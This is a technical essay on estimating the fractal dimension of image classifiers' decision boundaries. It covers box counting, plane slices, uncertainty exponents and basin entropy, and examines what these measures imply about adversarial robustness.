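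A log-log plot of C(r), the fraction of pairs of points within distance r of each other, has almost no usable range because C(r) rises from nearly 0 to nearly 1 while r increases by only 9%. A line drawn between C(r) = 1% and C(r) = 30% has a slope of about 170, although the points fill a space of dimension 3,072.

Burfitt and colleagues measure the spread as the difference between the largest and smallest distances, divided by the smallest. This ratio is about 0.1 for the 1,000 random points and approaches zero as the number of dimensions increases. For the CIFAR-10 training images they found 10.056, which means that the two most distant images are about 11 times as far apart as the two closest. Burfitt and colleagues call this small compared with the cube's diagonal of 55.426, but the comparison is misleading because the diagonal is a length, not a ratio.

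Real images are much less evenly spaced than random points, as we would expect if they occupy a small, structured part of the cube. Even so, the distances between 50,000 images span little more than one power of ten, and the extremes come from only two pairs. Burfitt and colleagues avoid the problem by sampling inputs and measuring the share that lie near the boundary, because the random error in that share does not grow with the number of dimensions.

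### Alexiev's test on trained networks

*Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (Alexiev, 2020) applied correlation dimension to trained image classifiers. It was an entry in a competition to predict, using only networks and their training data, how well the networks generalize to new images.

Alexiev took random batches of 128 training images, measured the distance between every two images in a batch, and counted the pairs with different labels that were closer than r, for a range of values of r. Alexiev then fitted a line to the logarithms of the counts and of r for each batch, and used the average slope over all batches as the dimension of the boundary between classes in the data, D₂(X).

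To get a corresponding number for the network, Alexiev used mixup, which blends two images x₁ and x₂ into λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with λ between 0 and 1. The network labeled the blended images, and the same calculation gave D₂(X_mixup). The final score was

M = |1 − D₂(X_mixup) / D₂(X)|.

A score near 0 was meant to indicate that the boundary is about as complex as the data, and therefore that the network generalizes well.

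The competition graded each measure by its conditional mutual information with the generalization gap, the difference between training and test performance. The grade runs from 0, for no relationship, to 1 (Mouton, 2024, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*). The calculation compares networks that share two training settings, such as learning rate and batch size, and keeps the worst result over all pairs of settings, which makes it harder for a measure to score well just by tracking one setting. Task 1 had 96 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and Task 2 had 54 trained on photographs of house numbers.

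| Sample used for Alexiev's measure | Range of distances (percentile setting) | Grade on Task 1 | Grade on Task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 batches of 128 images | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.041 | 0.020 |
| 150 batches of 128 images | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.020 |
| 100 batches of 96 images | 0.01 to 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| 100 batches of 128 images | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| 150 batches of 128 images | 0.01 to 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.011 |
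| Baseline for comparison (Jacobian norm) | | 0.0094 | 0.031 |

The baseline, the Jacobian norm, measures how strongly a network's outputs respond to small changes in its input. Alexiev's measure got a higher grade than the baseline on Task 1 and a lower one on Task 2 with every combination of settings. All of these grades are close to zero. According to Mouton, the winning entry averaged about 0.20 over the four tasks open to participants during development, including these two.

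Batches of 64 images often gave no result because they had too few points to calculate a dimension. Increasing the number of batches from 100 to 150 improved no grades and lowered two, which led Alexiev to suspect that the measure varies a lot between runs. By Eckmann and Ruelle's limit, the highest dimension that 128 points can show is only 4.2 when the slope is fitted over a tenfold range of distances. Averaging more batches can't raise that limit, since each slope comes from the 8,128 pairs within one batch. A single batch of 12,800 images would have about 82 million pairs and a limit of 8.2.

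A larger batch would still not measure the boundary's dimension. Suppose that points fill a plane evenly and a boundary of dimension D divides them. Two points closer than r can have different labels only if the first lies within about r of the boundary, and the share of points in that region is proportional to r^(2−D). The second must lie in a disk of radius r around the first, whose area is proportional to r². The number of such pairs therefore grows roughly as r^(4−D), which gives a slope of 3 for a straight boundary and 2.74 for a Koch curve. This slope differs from the boundary's dimension and falls as the boundary gets rougher. In n dimensions it would be 2n − D, so it depends heavily on how many dimensions the data fill.

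Alexiev also tested only generalization, not adversarial distances, so the low grades are weak evidence about boundary roughness and no evidence about robustness.

### From a slice to the whole boundary

A two-dimensional slice avoids these obstacles because a million cells cover it densely. The question is what its dimension implies about the full boundary. A plane that cuts through a sphere in ordinary space meets the surface in a circle, so the dimension falls from 2 to 1. In n dimensions, a typical plane that meets a set of dimension D cuts it in a set of dimension

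d = D − (n − 2).

For CIFAR-10, n − 2 is 3,070, so a smooth boundary of dimension 3,071 appears in a two-dimensional slice as a curve of dimension 1. Conversely, a boundary with dimension d in the slice suggests a full dimension of D = d + n − 2. A slope of 1.3 on the slice would correspond to a boundary of dimension 3,071.3.

Marstrand first proved a rule of this kind for lines that cut sets in the plane. Mattila (2023), in *A survey on the Hausdorff dimension of intersections*, gives the general version for Hausdorff dimension, which requires the set to have a finite, nonzero size when measured in its own dimension. Then, for almost every direction of the slicing plane, the positions that give a slice of exactly the predicted dimension have positive measure. A randomly placed plane therefore has some chance of giving the right answer, but one slice is not enough because the plane may also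 miss the set or cross an unusually simple part of it.

The rule is less complete for planes through a chosen point, such as an image. *Hausdorff dimension, intersection of projections and exceptional plane sections* (2015) proves that, through any point, almost every direction gives a slice of at most the predicted dimension, but the slice can have a lower dimension. Mattila reports that the points where almost no direction gives the predicted value form a set of dimension at most n − 2. A collection of 50,000 images has dimension 0, so the theorem doesn't rule out that all of them are such points. Random slices through images are therefore safer as a lower bound on D than as an estimate of it.

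Box-counting dimension sometimes breaks the rule completely. *Assouad dimension and fractal geometry* (2020) constructs a set whose box-counting dimension equals that of the whole space, although no plane meets it in more than three points. The construction starts with scattered points dense enough to have the full dimension, like the rational numbers on a line, and moves each one slightly so that no four lie in the same plane. *Intermediate dimensions of slices of compact sets* (2025) shows that the rule also fails for a family of dimensions between Hausdorff and box-counting dimension.

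A decision boundary between solid regions cannot vanish from its slices in this way, because any slice containing both labels must contain a boundary between them. For a trained network, both kinds of dimension are n − 1 anyway. The larger problem is that the theorems describe infinitely small scales, while a measured slope comes from a limited range of box sizes.

At a given box size, a slice can give a more accurate estimate of the dimension than the full grid. In a random slice of the average-brightness classifier, the boundary is a straight line and the box-counting slope is 1, which correctly implies that D = 3,071. The full grid gives 3,071.80 between 32 and 64 boxes per side, because each of its boxes also extends in 3,070 directions outside the slice.

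A slice can also make the folds look larger than they are. Suppose a classifier uses only two of the 3,072 color values, and its boundary is a Koch curve in those two. The full boundary has dimension 3,071.26, and a random slice shows a stretched copy of the curve with dimension 1.26, as the rule predicts. But a step of length 1 in a random direction typically changes each color value by only about 0.018. Boxes between 1/32 and 1 wide on the slice therefore measure folds between about 0.0006 and 0.018 wide in the two color values, and the smallest are much narrower than one brightness step. If the folds of a trained network depend on only a few directions, a random slice will enlarge them in the same way.

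### Random planes and attack planes

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show four slices of a deep network's boundary near a data sample. The boundary is highly curved in two slices and flat in a third. In the fourth, taken along random directions, it is very far from the sample. They report that this large distance is usual for networks trained on high-dimensional data and relate it to the large amount of random noise such networks tolerate.

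Suppose a flat boundary lies 0.25 from an image. A random plane through the image is almost parallel to the boundary, so a unit step in the best direction within the plane typically gets only about √(2/n), or 0.026, closer to the boundary. Within the plane, the boundary is therefore about 10 from the image. A slice of side 8 centered on the image would show a single label, even though a perturbation of length 0.25 is enough to change it.

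A plane that contains the direction found by an attack shows the same boundary at its true distance of 0.25. This makes attack planes more informative about adversarial perturbations, but the slicing rule is not guaranteed to hold for them. The rule covers "almost every direction", which allows exceptions with probability zero, and a random plane has probability zero of containing one particular attack direction. The same applies to planes through three images. The CIFAR-10 training set has about 2 × 10¹³ groups of three images, but a random plane has probability zero of belonging to any finite set of planes.

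The exceptions matter because the choice of plane depends on the boundary. An attack looks for directions in which the boundary is close, and training places the boundary between images of different classes, where it may fold differently than it does elsewhere. The direction of the slice also matters. A cut along the ridges of a corrugated roof is straight, while a cut across them is wavy. If the second direction of an attack plane follows the strongest curvature, the slice will always cut across the folds, and its dimension could be higher than that of a random slice through the same point.

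On an attack plane, d still correctly measures the boundary there, but d + n − 2 is not a reliable estimate of D. One compromise is to use an attack to find a boundary point near the image, then cut through that point in random directions. Each slice stays close to the image and always meets the boundary. According to the theorems that Mattila reviews, almost every direction gives the predicted dimension at almost every point of the boundary. The point found by the attack is not random, so it could be an exception, but almost every slice through it has at most the predicted dimension.

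## Estimating boundary dimension from the share of inputs near the boundary

Sampling inputs and counting those near the decision boundary gives an estimate of the boundary's dimension, D, without a grid or a slice. Let f(ε) be the fraction of inputs within distance ε of the boundary. If the inputs are spread evenly through n-dimensional space, f(ε) shrinks as ε^(n−D), so a log-log plot of f(ε) against ε has slope n − D, and subtracting that slope from n gives D.

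### From dimension to closeness

Suppose that inputs are spread evenly over a cube of side 1, so that f(ε) is the volume of the region within ε of the boundary. Divide the cube into boxes of side ε, of which N(ε) meet the boundary. Any point within ε of the boundary lies in one of these boxes or in a box next to one. A box and its neighbors together have volume (3ε)^n, so

f(ε) ≤ (3ε)^n N(ε).

In the other direction, two points in the same box are at most ε√n apart. Every box that meets the boundary therefore lies entirely within ε√n of it, and

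f(ε√n) ≥ ε^n N(ε).

N(ε) grows as ε^(−D), so both bounds scale as ε^(n−D). Hence

f(ε) ~ ε^α, with α = n − D.

The uncertainty exponent α is 1 for a smooth boundary, so halving ε halves the share of inputs within ε of the boundary. For a Koch curve in the plane, α is 2 − 1.26 = 0.74, so halving ε reduces that share to 60% of its previous value.

For CIFAR-10 the constants in the two bounds are enormous, so f and the box count can behave very differently at a given ε. This difference favors sampling. For the average-brightness classifier, whose boundary is flat, the full box count gave a dimension of 3,071.10 between 128 and 256 boxes per side. The l2 distance from a random input to this boundary follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.29, cut off at zero. For ε between 1/256 and 1/128, the slope of ln f against ln ε is therefore within 0.001 of 1, so sampling gives a dimension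 within 0.001 of the correct value, 3,071.

The slope still gives only an apparent dimension, which depends on the range of ε. The sine-curve classifier with 1,000 narrow oscillations has strands about 0.0005 apart, so every point in the band they cross is within 0.00025 of the boundary. As ε shrinks from 0.01 to 0.00025, f hardly falls, so α is close to 0 and the estimated dimension is close to 2. Below 0.00025, f shrinks in proportion to ε and the estimate drops to 1. Box-counting gave the same two values.

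The law also requires inputs to be spread evenly near the boundary. If their density falls to zero in proportion to the distance from a flat boundary, f shrinks as ε² and the slope is 2, whatever the boundary's dimension. The density of real images can fall this way between classes, so it is safer to estimate D from inputs sampled uniformly from a chosen region.

### Uncertain outcomes in dynamical systems

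Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) introduced the exponent α for systems that can settle into more than one long-term state. If we know the starting state only to within ε, the outcome is uncertain when a basin boundary lies within that distance. They defined α by how the volume of these uncertain starting states shrinks with ε, and related it to the boundary's dimension. Pelikan (1985), in *A dynamical meaning of fractal dimension*, treated the relation mathematically. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) argued that fractal basin boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems. Physicists still use the exponent. For example, Sales, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Adiabatic confinement and escape in an open billiard*, apply it to particles that bounce along a narrowing channel and leave through one of two openings.

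When α is small, measuring the starting state more precisely barely improves prediction. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* studies two model neurons that influence each other, each described by two variables. The pair settles into either regular or chaotic firing. The experiment moved starting states by ε in 25 random directions and recorded whether the outcome changed. The uncertain share fell only from 0.837 at ε = 2.5 to 0.368 at ε = 0.0098. The fitted α was 0.182, so the boundary's dimension is 4 − 0.182 ≈ 3.82. Reducing the uncertain share tenfold would require shrinking ε by a factor of 10^(1/0.182), or about 10^5.5 (the paper gives 10^5.6), compared with a factor of 10 for a smooth boundary.

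That prediction extends far beyond the data, which cover only a 256-fold range of ε. The exponent also depends on the fitting range. Fitting a line to all nine published shares gives an exponent of 0.15, while fitting only the six smallest distances gives 0.18. Ten other settings of the model gave exponents from 0.001 to 0.56, all below the value of 1 for a smooth boundary.

The experiment must have counted a starting state as uncertain if any of its 25 random moves changed the outcome, because single moves could not produce shares as high as 0.837. Only about 18% of starting states lead to regular firing, and a move changes the outcome only if exactly one of its two ends is among those states. That can happen for at most about 36% of moves. A classifier test requires a similar choice about how thoroughly to search around each input.

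### What basin entropy adds

The uncertainty exponent does not depend on how much boundary there is or how many outcomes meet at it. Daza, Wagemakers and colleagues (2016), in *Basin entropy*, proposed a measure that includes both. They divide the space into boxes of side ε, compute the outcomes of 25 starting states in each box, and let p_j be the share that leads to outcome j. The entropy of a box is the sum of p_j ln(1/p_j) over all outcomes. It is zero if all the states have the same outcome and ln m if m outcomes are equally common. The basin entropy S is the average over all boxes. If one boundary separates m outcomes, and they are equally common in every box that meets it, then

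S = c ε^α ln m,

where c measures the size of the boundary.

Daza and colleagues tested this on a damped oscillator that comes to rest in one of two positions. With weaker damping, the boundary winds through more of the space but stays smooth. For three damping strengths, the log-log plots of S against ε were parallel lines of slope 1 at different heights. The entropy can even distinguish between boundaries that fill the whole space and have α = 0. *Classifying basins of attraction using the basin entropy* (Daza, Wagemakers and Sanjuán, 2022) gives two examples with two outcomes each. One has an entropy of about 0.4 and the other about 0.69, the maximum for two outcomes.

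For a classifier, the height of the line for f(ε) reflects the size of the boundary. Basin entropy adds information about how many labels meet near the boundary and how evenly they mix. It also allows a test at a single ε, which is useful when measuring at many scales would take too much computation. Puy, Daza and colleagues (2021), in *A test for fractal boundaries based on the basin entropy*, average the entropy only over boxes that meet the boundary. A straight boundary in the plane gives an average of 0.4395 when the boxes are small disks, and they treat a clearly different value as evidence of a fractal. An older rule counts a boundary as fractal only if the average exceeds ln 2. In a driven oscillator, it found just 27% of the fractal boundaries that the new test identified.

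The test cannot distinguish a true fractal from a smooth boundary with waves about as wide as the disks, because either can change the average. It also loses most of its signal in high dimensions. Puy and colleagues found that the value for a flat boundary falls with the input dimension n roughly as 0.9/√n, which is 0.016 for CIFAR-10. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball of radius ε lies within about ε/√n of any plane through its center, so a flat boundary can cut through the ball and still leave almost all of it on one side. A few dozen random points in the ball would usually miss the other side, as would random steps from an input.

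### Random steps and attacks

One natural way to estimate f(ε) for a classifier is to move each sampled input by ε in a random direction and check whether the label changes. The other is to run an attack on each input and check whether it succeeds with a perturbation no longer than ε.

To compare them, suppose the boundary is flat and the inputs near it have density ρ, meaning that a thin layer of thickness t along either side holds a share ρt of all inputs. A perfect l2 attack succeeds for every input within ε of the boundary on both sides, so the attack share is 2ρε.

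A random step of length ε moves the input by εu toward or away from the boundary, where u is the component of a random unit vector in the direction perpendicular to it. The step crosses the boundary only if the input starts on the correct side and within ε|u|. The share of inputs that cross is therefore ρε times the average of |u|, which is about √(2/(πn)) when n is large. Dividing the attack share by the random-step share gives

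2 / √(2/(πn)) = √(2πn).

For n = 3,072, this ratio is about 139. Trying 25 random directions per input, as in the neuron experiment, raises the count about fivefold, to roughly 1/28 of the attack count.

Both shares are proportional to ε, so both methods give α = 1. On a log-log plot, the shares form parallel lines separated vertically by the factor of 139. The exponent therefore cannot distinguish vulnerability to random noise from vulnerability to the worst perturbation. Even a flat boundary produces the large difference between these vulnerabilities that Szegedy and colleagues observed.

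If the boundary is not smooth, the two methods may give different exponents. Suppose a classifier with one input assigns class B to a narrow interval around each of the numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, with the k-th interval 10^(−k) wide, and class A everywhere else. The boundary points crowd together near zero and have box-counting dimension 1/2, so the share of inputs within ε of the boundary shrinks as ε^(1/2). But a step changes the label only if exactly one of its ends lies in class B, and most of the intervals are so narrow that steps rarely start or end in them. The share of random steps that change the label therefore shrinks almost in proportion to ε, which suggests a smooth boundary.

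Joglekar, Ott and Yorke (2014) found a discrepancy of this kind in physics while studying how a small parameter change can switch a system's long-term behavior between chaotic and nonchaotic. Two seemingly similar definitions of an uncertain parameter value gave different exponents. Estimates of α for two classifiers are therefore comparable only if they come from the same procedure.

### Measurements of boundary volume

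Burfitt and colleagues applied the attack-based count to trained image classifiers. They wanted to measure the size of the decision boundary, which they call its volume, and based their method on a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. For a smooth (n − 1)-dimensional surface, the volume within ε of the surface is

V(ε) = 2ε (k₀ + k₂ε²/3 + k₄ε⁴/15 + …),

provided that ε is small enough for the surrounding layer not to overlap itself. Here k₀ is the surface area, and the other coefficients depend on curvature. For a sphere of radius R in ordinary space, k₀ = 4πR² and k₂ = 4π, and the later terms are zero. When ε is small, V is close to 2εk₀, so the share of sampled points near the boundary is proportional to its area.

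They sampled points from three regions:

- The whole cube of possible inputs.
- Small cubes around the training images, extending up to δ from the image in each coordinate.
- Similar cubes around 10,000 points on the boundary. They found each of these points by halving the line between two differently labeled training images ten times.

The distance δ was 0.2, except for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, where it was 0.05. Each measurement used 100,000 samples and a single ε between 0.0003 and 0.003, less than one brightness step.

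Burfitt and colleagues ran the fast gradient sign method on each sample. This attack calculates the gradient of the loss once and changes every coordinate by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. It takes little compute, and they expect it to work well on ReLU networks, which are linear over short distances. But far from the training data, the gradient in heavily trained networks was often so small that the computer rounded it to zero, and the attack then can't determine which way to change the input.

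The attack limits the l∞ length of a perturbation, while Weyl's formula uses l2 distance. Burfitt and colleagues argue that switching norms only multiplies the results by a constant, and calculate that the l2 distance to a random flat boundary is on average about 0.80 times the l∞ distance. This can't be right, because the l2 distance is never less than the l∞ distance. Their formula appears to be missing a factor of √n, and including it would make the ratio about 44 for CIFAR-10.

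A constant factor doesn't change α, but it can distort comparisons of boundary size. The ratio of l2 distance to l∞ distance from the boundary is 1 for a classifier that uses only one color value and 55.4 for the average-brightness classifier. If one network relies on a few pixels and another on many, the same l∞ limit covers layers of different l2 thickness around the two boundaries, so the counts of inputs within that limit differ even if the boundaries have equal areas.

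#### The dropout experiments

Burfitt and colleagues trained networks on three collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. Some networks were fully connected, with every unit receiving input from the whole previous layer, and others were convolutional, applying the same small filters across the image. They varied dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, from 0 to 50% of the last hidden layer. For each rate they trained ten networks from different random weights. They left out the results for the whole cube because these were noisy.

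| Convolutional networks | Dropout rates with the best test accuracy | Dropout rates with the least boundary near training images |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, plain gradient descent | Highest tested | Highest tested |
| Digits, Adam optimizer | About 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clothing | 0.3 to 0.4 | About 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

The amount of boundary near the training images was lowest at or just below the dropout rate with the best accuracy, but between the classes it generally grew as dropout increased. So the conclusion that better convolutional networks have smaller boundaries applies only to the cubes around training images.

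Fully connected networks showed no such consistent pattern. On digits, the boundary between classes shrank with dropout under plain gradient descent but grew under Adam, another training algorithm. On clothing, the boundary near the training images shrank steadily, and accuracy peaked where the boundary between classes was largest. On CIFAR-10, three peaks in accuracy coincided with three low points in the size of the boundary between classes, but the results were noisy. Burfitt and colleagues say that the best accuracy occurs near a turning point in one of the two measurements. This is weaker evidence than the convolutional results because either a maximum or a minimum of either curve would count.

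Even the cubes around training images contain few points close to those images in l2 distance. For CIFAR-10, a random point in a cube is about 6.4 from the image at its center when δ = 0.2, and about 1.6 when δ = 0.05. Paiton and colleagues' adversarial perturbations had length 0.25. The counts therefore describe the boundary among noisy versions of the training images. The experiments compared these counts with test accuracy rather than robustness.

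#### From volume to dimension

A count at one ε can't give α, because a large smooth boundary and a rough one can have the same number of points nearby. Burfitt and colleagues assumed that the boundary is smooth, at least approximately, and chose ε small enough for the count to grow nearly in proportion to it. Repeating the count at several distances and fitting

ln f(ε) = α ln ε + constant

would give α as the slope, and D would be n − α.

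They repeated the counts over a range of ε for ten networks trained on digits to check that the results were stable. In the whole cube and between classes, the counts grew slightly more slowly at larger distances, which they attribute to the attack missing more of the nearby boundary. Around the training images growth sped up, which they attribute to curvature. Slower growth would give a slope below 1 and make the boundary look fractal, while faster growth would give a slope above 1 and a dimension below n − 1, which is impossible for a boundary between solid regions. If their explanations are right, both departures from 1 would be errors in estimating the dimension.

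### Sample size and missed inputs

With M independent samples, the relative standard error of f is √((1 − f)/(fM)). At f = 0.001, an error of 2% requires about 2.5 million samples, and the 100,000 samples in the dropout experiments would give an error of 10%. Burfitt and colleagues calculate that their estimates are almost certain to be within 0.01 of the true share, but when the share is 0.01 or less, an error of that size could be as large as the share itself.

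For the one-color classifier, which compares a single color value with 0.3, the choice of estimator greatly changes the measured share of inputs near the boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, the attack share is 2ε and the random-step share is about 0.0144ε.

| Distance ε | Attack share | Samples for a 2% error | Random-step share | Samples for a 2% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 10,000 | 0.14% | 1.7 million |
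| 0.01 | 2% | 120,000 | 0.014% | 17 million |
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 1.2 million | 0.0014% | 170 million |

If two independent shares each have an error of 2%, and their distances from the boundary differ by a factor of 10, the slope between them has a standard error of about 0.012. If the distances differ only by a factor of 2, the standard error is 0.04. The errors in D are the same, since n is known exactly. Sampling can therefore determine a dimension near 3,071 to within a few hundredths, which a box count could not do.

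Random steps give an unbiased estimate of the quantity they measure, whereas an attack can miss a nearby boundary, which makes the measured share too low. The slope would not change if the attack found the same fraction of nearby boundaries at every ε, but that fraction probably varies because a single gradient becomes less reliable over longer distances.

Suppose an attack finds 95% of the nearby boundaries at ε = 0.001 but only 60% at ε = 0.01. For a flat boundary, the measured slope would be 0.80 instead of 1, and the dimension would appear to be 3,071.2. If training changes how well the attack works, two equally smooth networks can have different measured values of α. Running a stronger attack on a subset of inputs gives a partial check. If the stronger attack finds many more label changes, and the proportion it adds depends on ε, the original slope is unreliable.

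### A smooth sphere that looks fractal

Even a perfect attack and unlimited samples can give the wrong dimension if ε is too large. Suppose that the inputs are spread evenly through a ball of radius R and that the ball's surface is the decision boundary. The inputs farther than ε from the surface fill a smaller ball of radius R − ε, so

f(ε) = 1 − (1 − ε/R)^n.

In many dimensions, shrinking a ball slightly removes most of its volume. At ε = R/n, the smaller ball holds about 1/e of the inputs, or 37%, and the other 63% lie within ε of the surface. If we write s = nε/R, then for large n the share is close to 1 − e^(−s), and the slope of the log-log plot is

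s / (e^s − 1).

At s = 1 the slope is 0.58, so a smooth sphere would appear to have dimension n − 0.58 instead of n − 1. For R = 10 and n = 3,072, s reaches 1 at ε = 0.0033. At ε = 0.25, practically every input is within that distance of the boundary, and the slope is almost zero.

The direction of the error depends on where the inputs are. If they are spread evenly on both sides of the sphere, the layers outside it grow faster than the layers inside shrink, so the slope is above 1.

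| ε as a multiple of R/n | Share near the surface, inputs inside only | Slope, inputs inside only | Slope, inputs on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.16 | 3.01 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.995 | 1.00 |

The last column agrees with Weyl's formula, in which curvature adds terms in higher powers of ε. For a sphere of radius R, the first correction at ε = R/10 is 0.3% of the main term in three dimensions but about 16,000 times the main term in 3,072 dimensions, because the surface curves in 3,071 directions at once. The curvature terms may be much smaller for trained networks. Burfitt and colleagues cite measurements in which boundaries near real data were flat in almost all directions.

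Local slopes can reveal the error, as they do for box counts. For inputs inside the sphere, the slope rises from 0.58 to 0.95 when ε shrinks tenfold, while a fractal's slope would stay about the same. Shrinking ε also reduces the share of nearby inputs from 63% to 9.5%, so estimating that share with the same 2% relative error takes about 24,000 samples instead of 1,500. Shrinking ε tenfold again brings the slope to within 0.005 of 1 but requires about 250,000 samples.

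## Whether a rougher boundary must be easier to cross

The uncertainty exponent α gives the best argument that roughness causes vulnerability. The share of inputs within ε of the boundary is roughly

f(ε) = C ε^α,

where α is 1 for a smooth boundary and smaller for a fractal one. Suppose that two classifiers each have 10% of inputs within 0.25 of the boundary, but one has α = 1 and the other α = 0.5. Within 0.0025, the share is 0.1% for the smooth boundary and 1% for the rough one. An attacker limited to perturbations of that length could fool ten times as many inputs with the rough boundary.

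For small enough ε, the conclusion holds whatever the constants are. If the rough boundary has constant C₁ and exponent α₁, and the smoother one has C₂ and a larger exponent α₂, then the rough boundary has more inputs nearby whenever

ε < (C₁/C₂)^(1/(α₂ − α₁)).

That distance can be too small to matter. For example, the smooth boundary might have C₂ = 0.2 and α₂ = 1, and the rough one C₁ = 0.1 and α₁ = 0.9.

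| Distance ε | Share near the smooth boundary | Share near the rough boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.20% | 0.16% |
| 0.001 | 0.020% | 0.020% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0020% | 0.0025% |

The rough boundary exposes more inputs than the smooth one only when ε is below 0.001, a quarter of the smallest possible change to a stored image. At the distances an attacker would use, the smooth boundary exposes more inputs because its C is larger. For a smooth boundary, C is proportional to the boundary's area, with more weight where inputs are common. A trained network's α also returns to 1 at scales below its finest folds, so the smooth boundary's advantage at very small ε may never appear.

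### A similar power law for many networks

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) measured the share of correctly classified inputs that an attack could flip at each perturbation size ε. For small ε, this share grew as Aε^B, with B between 0.9 and 1.3. This held for linear classifiers, deep networks, adversarially trained networks and even a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. The networks therefore differed mainly in A.

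Their explanation is that an attack with a small ε succeeds when the two highest class scores are nearly equal. If the gaps between those scores are spread smoothly down to zero, the share of inputs with a gap below some small value is proportional to that value, which gives an exponent of B = 1. A smooth boundary with inputs on both sides would give the same exponent.

B depends on the attack as well as the boundary, so it does not measure dimension alone. When Cubuk and colleagues used an attack that pushes each input toward its least likely class, B rose to between 1.8 and 2.5. If B were equal to α, a value of 2 would imply a boundary of dimension n − 2, which is too low to separate two solid regions.

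The ranking of networks by robustness also depended on ε, so a ranking at one ε may not hold at another. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, adversarial training helped greatly against large perturbations. But when each color value could change by only 0.2 of a brightness level, an ordinary network, NASNet-A, lost less accuracy than the adversarially trained ones.

### Flat boundaries nearby and fractal boundaries far away

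The classifier that compares an image's average brightness with 1/2 has a flat boundary, which has the lowest possible dimension. A CIFAR-10 image with an average of 0.518 is at an l2 distance of 1 from this boundary. Lowering each of the image's 3,072 color values by 0.018, or 4.6 of 255 brightness levels, moves it across. Any linear classifier with equal-sized weights is just as fragile at that distance, whatever the signs of the weights.

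A fractal boundary can be harmless if it lies in a wide gap between the classes. Suppose that, along one direction in the input space, every class A image has a coordinate below −1 and every class B image has one above 1. Near coordinate 0, the boundary is a row of Koch curves, each 0.3 wide and less than 0.09 high, which continue unchanged in all the other directions. Its dimension is 3,071.26, but every image is more than 0.9 away from it. A flat boundary at coordinate 0.95 would have a lower dimension, 3,071, but could be just over 0.05 away from some class B images.

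This agrees with the definition in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018). Under that definition, a boundary is robust to perturbations of length ε if its shortest distance to the data exceeds ε, whatever its shape. In the gap example, f(ε) is zero for every ε up to 0.9, so α describes the boundary among evenly spread points but not among real inputs.

Dimension also stays the same if we squeeze the input space, including the data and the boundary, a hundredfold in one direction. Each old box, once squeezed, fits into a new box of the original size, and stretching a new box back out gives a slab that about 100 old boxes can cover. The box count therefore changes by at most a constant factor, which does not affect the limiting slope. But if the shortest path from an input to the boundary has length 1 and runs in the squeezed direction, its length falls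 to 0.01. For a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction, C grows a hundredfold and α remains 1. Expressing one input feature in meters instead of centimeters has this effect.

The choice of norm changes adversarial distances but not the boundary's box-counting dimension. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider two classes on concentric spheres. The best boundary for l2 perturbations is a sphere halfway between them, while the best boundary for l∞ perturbations comes much closer to the inner sphere in places. For radii of 1 and 3 in 3,072 dimensions, their formula puts the l∞ boundary within an l2 distance of 0.05 of the inner sphere, compared with 1 for the halfway sphere.

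### How much closer folds can bring a boundary

Suppose every point of a boundary lies within distance *a* of a flat surface. An input at distance *d* from the surface is then at least *d* − *a* from the boundary. If a boundary point were closer, the input could reach the surface through that point by a path shorter than *d*, but no path to the surface is shorter than *d*. Wiggles of height 0.01 can therefore reduce a distance of 1 to no less than 0.99, whatever the boundary's box-counting dimension.

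Narrow folds can reduce every input's distance to the boundary by nearly the full amplitude of the folds. The sine-curve classifier's boundary oscillates between heights −0.1 and 0.1 with a period of 0.001. A point at height 0.3 always has a crest almost directly below it, so it is about 0.2 from the boundary, compared with 0.3 from a flat boundary at height 0. Points on the other side are also about 0.1 closer, whereas moving a flat boundary by 0.1 would bring it closer to one class and take it farther from the other.

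Folding causes this loss, but its size depends on the height of the waves. If the waves were a tenth as high, the loss would be 0.01, and their box-counting slope would still be close to 2, over a shorter range of box sizes. In a fractal built from smaller and smaller bumps, the total height of the bumps limits how close the boundary can come, while the dimension depends on how fast the bumps shrink.

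### Curvature, random noise and worst-case noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, ask how much longer a random perturbation must be than the best adversarial one. They also study cases in between, in which an attacker may use only a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space but can choose the best perturbation within it. If the boundary is flat and the adversarial distance is r, the attacker needs a perturbation of length about

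r √(n/m).

Where the boundary is nearly flat, a perturbation confined to a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space must be about √(n/m) times as large as the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary, because only about √(m/n) of the direction perpendicular to the boundary lies in the subspace. When m = 1, the perturbation is random noise along a line, and the factor is about √n, or 55 for CIFAR-10, although it varies widely between random directions. When m is 1% of n, the factor is about 10. Noise that is mostly random can therefore still be dangerous if an attacker controls a small part of it.

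For curved boundaries, Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by fitting balls. At each boundary point, they take the largest ball that touches the point and stays on one side, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller radius. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest such radius anywhere on the boundary. They prove that the factor stays close to √(n/m), up to constants, if

κ r ≤ 0.2 m/n,

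with a further constant that makes the condition stricter when m is small. If m is 1% of n and r = 0.25, every ball must have a radius of at least 125, more than twice the diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube. Neither a Koch-type boundary nor a boundary with sharp edges can meet the condition, since no ball fits into a corner.

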